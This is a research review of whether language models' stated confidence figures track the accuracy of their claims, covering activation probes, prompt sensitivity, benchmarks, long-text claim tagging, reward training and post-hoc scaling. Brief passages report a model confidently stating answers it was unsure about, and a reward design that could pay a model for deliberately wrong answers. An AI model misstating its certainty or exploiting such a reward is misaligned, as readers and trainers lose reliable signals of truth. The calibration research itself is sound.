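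The same figure can therefore be scored against two outcomes. One AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a second measures how well it separates answers the model keeps from those it withholds. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the second was higher by 0.16 on average. With token probabilities instead of stated confidence, the average gap in the four models that answered without written reasoning was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero.

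The gap alone doesn't rule out that stated confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Suppose a model estimates this probability for each answer and withholds every answer below 60%. Its estimates would perfectly predict which answers it withholds, but they would predict which answers are correct only as well as the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

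Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without written reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, so Kumaran used them as a proxy for the evidence about truth. The rest of the stated confidence still predicted which answers the model would withhold, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. If it had been further evidence about the truth, it should have predicted both.

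Error could still explain this result. A model might overrate an answer for a bad reason and then keep the answer because it overrates it. The remainder would then predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is true, as Kumaran found. So the analysis can't easily separate a readiness to stand by the answer from a mistaken estimate of its chance of being right. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can match the truth poorly and still count as confidence. The difference between these two explanations matters little to a reader who needs to know whether a claim is true.

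Gemma 4 31B's decision whether to withhold an answer can be predicted from its activations before it sees any prompt about withholding answers. Kumaran trained one simple classifier to predict this decision from the activations just after the answer, and another to predict whether the answer was correct. The first reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the second 0.66. The decision was much harder to predict at the end of the question, before the model had answered (0.68). The two classifiers relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so an answer's position along one was a poor guide to its position along the other.

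To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model along the remaining direction changed how often it withheld its answers.

Both papers find a state just after the answer that token probabilities explain only in part, and both link it to the figure the model later gives. The earlier paper describes this state as a sophisticated self-evaluation of the answer's quality, while the later one describes it as a readiness to commit that is only loosely tied to the truth. These descriptions are compatible if the model evaluates something like whether the answer is good enough to give. The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and question set, so the evaluation carries some information about truth.

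The two papers are not independent of each other, since Kumaran led both and the internal evidence comes mostly from Gemma models. Miao and Ungar (2026), whose study is summarized in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), provide some outside support. They also found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

### The same answer can get a different figure

If the probability reflected a settled judgment of a claim, rewording the claim or moving it elsewhere in the conversation shouldn't change it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested the effect of rewording on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They supplied the answer and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer a probability 11 percentage points higher than an accepted alternative form of the same answer. The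 standard form is also closer to how the models phrase their own answers.

The probabilities differed less between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one than between two correct phrasings. The correct answer got only 6 points more than the wrong one, and in 22% of the pairs it got less. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions got 18% on average, so the models did react to answers that made no sense. One would expect these results if the probability reflects how well an answer fits the question. "She died in Tallinn" and "She died in Riga" both fit a question about where a Baltic mapmaker died, so fit is little help in choosing between them.

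Token probabilities are no more reliable as a reference point, because they depend on the prompt that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang measured them for the same answers after two different prompts. The average was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The probabilities also ranked the answers better after the original prompt, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.57. The stated figures were held fixed, so their AUROC stayed at 0.70. A researcher could therefore reject the token-probability account only because they measured the probabilities after the wrong prompt. Kumaran and colleagues took theirs from the run that produced the answers, so their result is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

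The percentage a model gives also depends on whose answer it appears to be rating. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six open models rate every option of multiple-choice exam questions. Each option appeared once as the model's own reply and once inside the user's message. The models' percentages were 18 points higher on average when the option appeared as their own reply. The difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2.

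The researchers put each of the four options into the reply in turn, so the effect comes from how the prompt presents the answer, not from any knowledge that led the model to prefer it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". On a version of the exam without listed options, the average difference was 16.5 points. Kim and Kang found a weaker effect when the prompt didn't say whose answer it was. On questions that a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer.

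This matters for the two ways of tagging a long text. In free tagging, every claim is in the model's own reply, but in fixed-text tagging, a user may paste the text into the request. The sentence about Riga could therefore get a lower probability in fixed-text tagging, even though the model has the same information about Ravnskog in both cases.

A model's stated confidence can change with the length of the conversation. Tran studied short-answer dialogues in which the user kept asking again, agreeing or objecting. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as these dialogues went on, even where its accuracy stayed flat, while a score based on token probabilities often rose. The format of the request also affects the number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared two ways of asking for several probability estimates, one of which also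 asked for a weight with each estimate. The test used problems with a calculable answer, not the model's own claims. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points, although using the weights to combine a given set of estimates made almost no difference.

### From one answer to a page of claims

These experiments mostly concern one short answer with one figure, so applying them to a tagged biography is an inference. In the main Gemma experiment, long instructions separated the answer from the rating, so the model had to carry its evaluation across them. In the biography, "(90%)" comes straight after the sentence, so the model may not need to store anything and could work out the figure from the sentence at that point. The request for figures also comes before the biography, so the model is no longer evaluating its claims unprompted.

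An evaluation of the Riga sentence would have to combine all five of its details, and we can't tell from the experiments on short answers whether the result would reflect the weakest detail, the average or the last one. Information about confidence may also be more spread out in a long sentence or paragraph, as it was in Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers. In that model, the information was spread across the reasoning, especially towards its end, and blanking out the activations at the line break had no effect on the rating.

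The earlier figures are also part of the text that the model continues. When it rates the sentence about the medal, it has already written six percentages, the last three of them 80%. A next-token predictor tends to continue such a run, so the fourth 80% could be partly a copy of the other three. This can't happen when the model gives a single answer with a single figure.

Commitment may also work differently in long texts. In Kumaran's second stage, the model could still withdraw its answer, but it has already chosen to include every sentence in a finished biography. If the figures mainly follow the model's readiness to stand by a claim, then claims that would get the lowest figures may never appear, and the rest would bunch together near the top. That would be one explanation for a page full of figures in the 90s, but it leaves open whether those figures track accuracy.

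Some of this is easy to test without access to the model's internals. A researcher could keep the medal sentence fixed, change the six figures before it to 95% or to 40%, and see whether the model's next figure rises or falls with them. A researcher with access could also repeat the swap experiment inside one text, by exchanging the activations at the ends of two sentences. If each sentence then received the other's figure, the mechanism that Kumaran and colleagues found for trivia answers would also operate in the biography.

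## Do the figures that models give when simply asked track accuracy?

On short factual questions, some recent models give clearly lower figures to the answers they get wrong. There is less evidence on long text, and it is less encouraging. Most of it comes from older models that rated their claims after writing them. All of these models stated their confidence on request, without special training for the task.

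### Short answers

Meyer and colleagues describe the early research as mixed. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that a chatbot's stated confidence can be a better guide than its token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models were systematically overconfident, the prompt greatly affected the figures, and no way of asking was always best. Small models still do poorly. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned in writing before stating its confidence, but on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, its figures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

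The most alarming numbers come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. On its August 2025 leaderboard, models answered between 3% and 25% correctly, and their calibration errors, measured with a variant of ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps, ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, had already found significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. *Humanity's Last Exam* includes only questions that several leading models had failed, so a similar model can look badly overconfident on it even if it is well calibrated on expert questions in general.

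*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test of newer models. It put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, covering spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that no one could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

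Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so writing 82.7% every time would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual figures scored better than that, so they were informative. Part of the gain probably comes from the mix of questions, since the better models wrote about 25% on the unknowable ones and high figures on the calculations. Telling these two kinds of question apart is easier than finding the one wrong answer among ten similar ones.

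The same test shows why Brier scores are a poor way to rank models. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini. Giving a probability of 70.5% for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's figures improved on that constant by 0.103. Gemini's figures improved on the constant for its own accuracy by only 0.040, but it reached a similar score because it answered more questions correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of models by ECE or Brier score.

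Some strong models barely vary their confidence figures. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, averaging 98, but got 83% right. On a separate chart-reading test, it again averaged 98 and got 97% right. Its nearly constant figure was therefore well calibrated on charts but 16 points too high on documents.

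The true gap on documents is probably smaller. The grading software looked for set phrases and rejected some correct answers that were written differently, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such variants, 46 answers across the six models changed from wrong to right.

Other evidence on recent models is also mixed. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that, by its measure, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were generally more confident when they were right, but Llama 4 Scout was not. Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. That finding concerns how the model worded its answers, not percentages, but it is a reason to doubt that a model that sounds confident is sure of its answer.

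### The same trivia answers, rated in several ways

The best results for plain requests come from 99 TriviaQA questions that Meyer and colleagues put to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model for an answer and a probability together, then showed it the answer in a separate request and asked for the probability that the answer was true. They also measured how many of three further answers agreed with the first.

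| Model | Signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated afterwards | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Sampling agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated afterwards | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sampling agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.79 |

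DeepSeek Flash got 91% of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 92%, so assigning those probabilities to every answer would have scored 0.083 and 0.074. The probabilities the models stated with their answers scored clearly better. Those DeepSeek stated afterwards ranked the answers well but scored worse than the constant because they were too low, averaging 78%. Averaging the stated probability with sampling agreement helped DeepSeek slightly and mostly hurt Claude, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

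The exact values are uncertain because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. The researchers also rechecked only the answers the automatic scoring had marked wrong. This raised accuracy by about four points, but any wrong answers the scoring had accepted would still count as right.

To test whether wording matters, Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the probabilities again with two other prompts. One was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The figures moved by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model and the prompt, and between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed the 80% threshold. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.93 with the paraphrase and to 0.91 with the reversed question, while the paraphrase raised DeepSeek's from 0.92 to 0.94.

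Some of Claude's changes may be random, because the researchers couldn't control the randomness of its replies through its interface. Asking the original question twice would have shown how much of the change was random. But the cause makes little difference to a reader who checks every claim rated below 80%. In a text with 100 claims, a handful would move on or off that reader's list for reasons unrelated to the facts.

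### Claims in long answers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* is the main early study. When the three smallest models it tested rated each claim in their biographies from 0 to 10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 27% for Llama 3, 42% for Qwen2 and 45% for Mistral, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.71. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 had ECEs of about 11%, but their AUROCs were only 0.73 and 0.72. Sampling agreement had the lowest ECEs on biographies of any single method tested, around 10%. Combining it with the model's own ratings cut the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to about 4%.

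Averaging the ratings over a whole answer improved the models' scores. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, Mistral's error fell from 10% per claim to 4.4% per answer. Ratings also declined from the beginning of a text to its end, which is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that later claims in a biography are less accurate.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested stronger models on 500 biographies. Once each text was complete, the researchers extracted its claims and had a model rate each one separately by choosing among six phrases, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%). The last column below gives the score for assigning every claim the same probability, equal to the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

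| Model | Claims supported | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The ratings contained some information, but none of the five models' ratings beat the constant, so a reader who knew the average accuracy would have done at least as well by assigning that probability to every claim. Comparing each claim with ten other versions of the biography worked better, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.79, and beat the constant for four of the five models.

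This is the opposite of the trivia results, where stated figures beat sampling agreement. The models here are older, there are more samples, and the labels are stricter, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. The labels probably make the ratings look worse than they are, because true facts missing from Wikipedia count as errors.

Whole sentences were harder still to rate, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.67. Wikipedia fully supported only 46% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sentences, compared with 72% of its claims. If the model's calibration errors were all due to overconfidence, its average rating was about 93% for a claim and 91% for a sentence, even though a sentence in these texts contained about five claims and so had more chances to be wrong. The 80% on Ravnskog's Riga sentence, which has five details, could easily be too high for the same reason.

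### What five false claims can show

Very few studies test the probabilities an ordinary model gives when a user asks for one beside each claim as it writes. *LoVeC* includes such models as baselines for its trained ones. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) builds confidence estimation into an agent that writes research reports, which is more elaborate than a plain request. The closest test with a recent model is Meyer and colleagues' audit of 100 claims about 20 people, in which DeepSeek Flash wrote each probability together with its claim.

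A second model labeled the claims without seeing the probabilities, and the researchers then corrected its labels. In the corrected labels, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted 5 and left 12 undecided. The average probability was 91.9% for supported claims and 83.0% for contradicted ones. One of the contradicted claims had a probability of 90% or more. The AUROC was 0.884, excluding the undecided claims.

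Five false claims are enough to show that the figures are probably not random, but too few to show how well they rank the claims. If the figures were random and the claims independent, an AUROC this high would occur less than 1% of the time. But each false claim accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, so a sixth with a higher probability than every true claim would reduce it from 0.88 to 0.74. Any of the 12 undecided claims could be the sixth, and so could a claim the second model wrongly labeled as supported, since the researchers rechecked only the contradictions.

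The audit can't show whether DeepSeek was overconfident. The model gave the 88 decided claims an average probability of 91%, and 94% of them were true, so it was slightly underconfident on those. If all 12 undecided claims were false and had similar probabilities, accuracy across all 100 claims would be 83%, and the model would be overconfident by about 8 points.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can give its false claims a high average probability, which Meyer and colleagues treat as a central failure. If a model marks half its claims 95% and half 85%, and both figures are exactly right, most of its errors will be among the claims marked 85%, and the average figure on a false claim will be 87.5%. To find out whether the 83% is too high, researchers need to know how often claims marked about 83% are true, and this audit has too few such claims. At the same error rate, collecting 50 false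 claims would take about 900 decided claims.

### Obscure subjects and facts looked up

Models make more errors about little-known people, so to be useful, their ratings should be lower for claims about those people. The ratings from the small models in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* apparently weren't low enough. Llama 3's ratings had an error of 27% on biographies, which included people of varying fame, but only 3.5% on LongFact. This is probably because the ratings were high on both sets and most LongFact claims were correct. The ratings didn't separate correct claims from mistakes any better on LongFact, where the AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.71 on the biographies.

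Newer models lower their figures when a question is plainly unanswerable, as the better ones did for the kiosk in Madrid. A question about a minor mapmaker is harder, because the model can produce a plausible answer from general information about mapmakers. Testing whether models also lower their figures for obscure people would require scoring tagged biographies of famous and obscure people separately, and the 20 people in the DeepSeek audit are too few to split.

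Searching the web makes models' answers more accurate but can make their confidence figures less reliable. In *Look It Up*, whose latest experiments date from August 2026, Kale (2025) tested four models on 783 questions about facts from before their training ended. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73% to 87%. But calibration got worse for all four models because having search available inflated their confidence. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, GPT-5 was right only 71% of the time even with search, and the other models did worse. Most of these errors came from poorly chosen search terms or sources.

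The number of searches was itself a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. On the older facts, GPT-5-mini was right on 94% of the questions it answered without searching, 86% of those it answered after one search, and 65% of those it answered after two.

Sánchez found a milder version of the problem when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones. Among the answers that Anthropic's Fable 5 rated 90 or above, the share that were right fell from 95% to 89%, while the average rating fell by only one point. Sánchez also describes an exchange in which the same model presented accurate tables from the study's files alongside three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. This is a single case, and the exchange included no probabilities. Still, separate figures would be most useful in text that mixes true and false claims like this, if the false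 ones got lower figures.

### If errors become rare

One objection is that better models will make the figures unnecessary. If 199 of the 200 claims in a report are true, a reader might reasonably trust all of them.

When errors are rare, the usefulness of the figures depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the figures help readers find it. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, and flagging every claim whose figure is below some threshold catches 80% of the false claims along with 10% of the true ones. If 100 claims are false, the reader checks 170 claims and finds 80 errors. If only 10 are false, the reader checks 107 and finds 8. Each check is much less likely to find an error in the second case, but finding 80% of the errors without the figures would take about 800 checks in either case. So the figures still save a lot of work when errors are rare, as long as they remain equally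 good at ranking claims.

Whether they do varies from model to model. In the document test by Sánchez, with only the relevant documents in the folder, Fable 5 made 13 errors in 123 answers. Eight of the 13 were among the 26 answers it had rated below 90, so checking about a fifth of the answers would have found more than half of the errors. GPT-5.6-sol made 21 errors and rated all of them at 90 or above. With irrelevant documents added, four of the five answers it rated below 90 were wrong, but 22 more errors were above that line. (These counts include three attempts at each question, so the same mistake can appear more than once.)

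Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the harder version of the test had a confidence of at least 80. The share falls to about half under Sánchez's provisional regrading, but a reader who trusted every answer with a confidence that high would still miss those errors.

Errors also aren't rare on some kinds of questions, and a newer model doesn't always make fewer of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to rely on memory, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Figures could be especially useful for these extra answers, because a reader can't tell which ones the older model would have withheld.

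Very accurate models would also need to give finer-grained figures than they tend to. If 99.5% of claims are true, the useful distinction may be between 99.9% and 97%, but Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other figure. Fable 5 got 97% of the chart questions right, but its average confidence on them was 89.

Testing such models on long text will be expensive. If 1% of claims are false, researchers have to check about 5,000 claims to find 50 errors. Automatic checkers with the error rates seen so far would produce hundreds of false alarms on that many claims, and people would have to sort them out.

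## Can training or later correction make the figures reliable?

Training can make a small model's figures much better calibrated, and sometimes much better at ranking sentences. Correcting the figures afterwards takes less work, but a correction that only rescales them can't improve how well they rank sentences. Both methods need claims that people or software have already checked.

### A reward that favors the right number

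In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For this to produce reliable confidence figures, the average score must be highest when the figure matches how often such claims are true. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

Suppose a model writes many claims that it can't tell apart, and 70% of them are true. It writes the same figure q on all of them and earns 1 minus the squared error, as in the Brier score. Its average reward is

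0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3 × [1 − q²] = 0.79 − (q − 0.7)²

which is highest at q = 0.7. A logarithmic reward, ln q for a true claim and ln(1 − q) for a false one, is also highest there. A reward based on the absolute error isn't proper, and pays most for writing 100%.

| Figure written | Reward from squared error | Logarithmic reward | Reward from absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
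| 70% | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.71 | −1.39 | 0.70 |

A proper reward also favors giving higher probabilities to the claims that are more likely to be true, if the model has the information to separate them. Suppose half the claims are 90% likely to be true and half are 50% likely. Writing those figures gives an average squared-error reward of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for writing 70% on every claim. If the model can't separate the two groups, the best it can do is write 70% on every claim.

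Training often rewards correct answers as well, and then the choice of proper scoring rule matters. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), designed for short answers, gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, marked 50%, averages 0.25 points, while a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% scores 0. With a logarithmic penalty, the first answer would average −0.19, so the deliberately wrong one would score higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites this loophole as the reason to use a penalty with an upper limit. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports a proof that, for a particular class of proper scoring rules, the combined reward favors both the most probable answer and a calibrated confidence figure.

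### LoVeC: a trained score after every sentence

*LoVeC*, from Zhang and colleagues, applies this idea to long text. They trained Llama-3-8B in four steps:

1. The model wrote answers about subjects from WildHallu, which has 7,919 of them. The researchers kept a tenth of the subjects for testing.
2. GPT-4o compared each sentence with search results about the subject and scored its factuality from 0 to 10.
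3. The researchers attached these scores to the sentences and trained the model to imitate the result.
4. They trained it further with one of two methods, DPO or GRPO.

DPO (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of texts with identical sentences. One text has the checker's scores and the other has random wrong ones, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own scores, and training favors answers whose reward is above the group's average. Checking all these answers with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so a frozen copy of the original model checked them using the same search results.

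The GRPO reward is logarithmic. If the checker finds a share f of a sentence correct and the model's score, divided by 10, is c, the core of the reward is f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c). This is highest when c equals f, so the model learns to state how much of a sentence is right, which isn't quite the chance that the whole sentence is true. The reward is almost indifferent to truth itself. In the published code, a wholly true sentence scored 10 earns 33.1 points, and a wholly false sentence scored 0 earns 31.6. (Zhang and colleagues report that the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before.)

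The table shows results for fixed-text tagging on the test subjects. The sampling method in the third row comes from *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Rank correlation with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked directly | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Untrained model, asked to rate each sentence in its paragraph | 0.221 | 0.13 |
| Sampling agreement (*LUQ*) | 0.215 | 0.57 |
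| Imitation of checked scores only | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 |

After GRPO, the calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.221 in the second row, and the rank correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.13. Most of the improvement in ranking came from imitation. The GRPO reward mainly moved the scores to the right level. During that stage, the calibration error fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.025, while the rank correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.57.

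The scores also held up on subjects outside the training set. On biographies, the GRPO model had a calibration error of 0.042 and a rank correlation of 0.65. On PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies, the figures were 0.062 and 0.63. The model trained only by imitation ranked biography sentences fairly well (0.56), but its calibration error was 0.26, so the reward helped most where accuracy differed from the training set. Because the biographies mix famous and obscure people, some of the rank correlation may come from differences between texts rather than between sentences in the same text.

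When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores in a text from the models, rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for the GRPO model and from 0.60 to 0.52 for the DPO model. They suggest that earlier scores serve as an anchor, and see no evidence of harmful bias. But the result means that each score depends on the ones before it. A run of low scores is a good clue that the subject is obscure, so following it would improve the ranking of claims across subjects without improving it within a text. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models were trained only with the earlier scores visible.

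There is some evidence that the GRPO model treats the scores as quantities. After a false sentence about a piece of software, its most likely score was 2, followed by 3, 4 and 5. For the model trained only by imitation, the most likely score was 0, followed by 10. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model can learn which numbers to write by imitation without learning that 1 is closer to 0 than 10 is.

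### A similar reward that didn't work

*Think Through Uncertainty* reports a much less successful attempt with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B broke its answers into atomic claims and gave each a confidence. Each true claim earned one point, and any claim, true or false, could earn up to one point for a confidence with a small squared error. After training, about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

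The researchers found two causes. As the model became more accurate, most of its claims were true, so giving every claim high confidence earned a high reward. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims. The difference in reward between two answers comes mostly from how many of their claims are true, which obscures the smaller effect of better confidence figures.

DPO on pairs of answers with the same claims but different figures gave better results. A second stage used GRPO to train for accuracy and excluded the figures from that training. On FactBench, a set of real user requests, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the best version of the joint reward.

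Even the improved figures were poor probabilities. On FactBench, where 84.4% of the claims were correct, the model's Brier score was 0.195, but assigning 84.4% to every claim would have scored a better 0.132. On biographies the model scored 0.268, while giving every claim the same average figure would have scored 0.225. The figures can still help a program drop doubtful claims, but a reader who treats them as literal probabilities would do better to use the average for every claim.

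It is hard to say why GRPO worked in one study and not the other. LoVeC's reward gives very little weight to truth, which removes one of the causes of failure. But GRPO also failed in the second study when the researchers rewarded only the figures (AUROC 0.60). The two studies also used different units, questions and checkers. The second study's checker, VeriScore, rejects many true claims, and such errors make any set of figures look worse at ranking claims.

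The model's existing confidence signal may also limit what training can achieve. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which studied one confidence figure per answer, found signs that the model already has a weak confidence signal before this training, and that training mainly improves how the late layers turn it into a number. If long text works the same way, training can't produce a low figure for a false claim when the model has no internal signal of doubt about it.

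*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) mainly rewards sentence-level figures for matching a separate measure of the model's own confidence, with a smaller Brier-based term for accuracy. A figure can match that measure perfectly even when the sentence is false.

### Rewarding text that helps readers forecast

An earlier approach scores the reader's predictions instead of the model's figures. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. The text may express confidence in percentages or in words.

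They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the topic, and the model wrote many paragraphs for each request. A larger model summarized these into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary would give that band 90% confidence. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

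In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph without knowing which question a reader would have to answer from it. Two other trained models acted as the reader. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it was higher when the reader gave that answer 70% than when it gave it 20%. The reward was lowest when the paragraph led the reader to a confident wrong answer.

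Band and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to make forecasts using the paragraphs and to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as the ones they made from text by a version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. Simulated readers gave closely matching results. The improvement in calibration also held for science and biomedical questions, though this was tested only with simulated readers.

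This training scores each paragraph on one question, so it checks few claims directly. Even so, the model's confidence in individual claims was reasonably calibrated when it wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it hadn't trained for. To measure this, Claude 2 extracted the claims and converted phrases such as "I believe" into percentages, so the result depends partly on that conversion.

The published example, about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, has the same problem as the Riga sentence. It gives a single figure, 75%, to the statement that Byrne was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. Byrne did design cars for Ferrari but never worked for McLaren, so the figure covers both a true detail and a false one.

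### Correcting the figures afterwards

The methods described so far change the model. The remaining methods work only on its output, so they can produce a figure that the model never wrote, or no figure for individual claims.

| Method | Source of the figure that the reader sees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training, as in LoVeC | The model writes it | Access to the model's weights, and checked text |
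| Temperature or Platt scaling | A formula changes an existing score | A set of checked claims |
| Sampling agreement | Software compares several drafts | Extra drafts for every answer |
| Conformal filtering | One figure for the whole text | Checked texts of the same kind |

Temperature scaling converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back. Researchers choose T by fitting it to checked claims. Suppose claims marked 90% are true 75% of the time. Setting T to 2 changes 90% to 75%, but it also changes 99% to 91% and 60% to 55%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also change 50%, which temperature scaling leaves the same.

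Neither method can improve the ranking. Scaling with T = 2 keeps all the claims in the same order, so if the Riga sentence has a lower figure than the Tallinn sentence before scaling, it still has a lower one afterwards. AUROC depends only on this order, so the Ravnskog biography would still score 0.81. If a true claim and a false claim both have 80%, they get the same new figure. Separating them requires new information, such as the subject's fame or a comparison with other drafts.

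In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli and colleagues tested both kinds of scaling on five models. Their own method splits an answer into claims and scores each one by sampling agreement, the model's own assessment, or a mixture of the two. The assessment is a stated confidence for closed models such as GPT-4o and an average token probability for open ones.

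Low calibration error was again a poor guide to usefulness. Platt scaling nearly removed Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on trivia questions but left a Brier score of 0.249, almost exactly the score from assigning 50% to every answer. For GPT-4o, the claim-level method had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling (0.006 against 0.096), but a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.165) and a worse AUROC (0.62 against 0.77).

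The method failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises. An example would be "Why did Ravnskog turn down the Nobel Prize?" A model that accepts the premise can produce several plausible reasons, and assessing each reason does not reveal that the event never happened. GPT-4o's claim-level calibration error on these questions was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling and 0.112 for a method that cross-examines the model for contradictions. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that questions like these need an active check, such as cross-examination or a search for evidence.

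Checking whether several sampled drafts agree can improve ranking because the extra drafts provide new information. *LUQ* splits each draft into sentences and uses a small classifier to judge whether the other drafts support or contradict each one. It averages the results into one uncertainty score for the model's answers to a question. On biographies, the correlation between this score and factual accuracy was −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro but only −0.60 for GPT-4, which made fewer errors and declined to answer more often.

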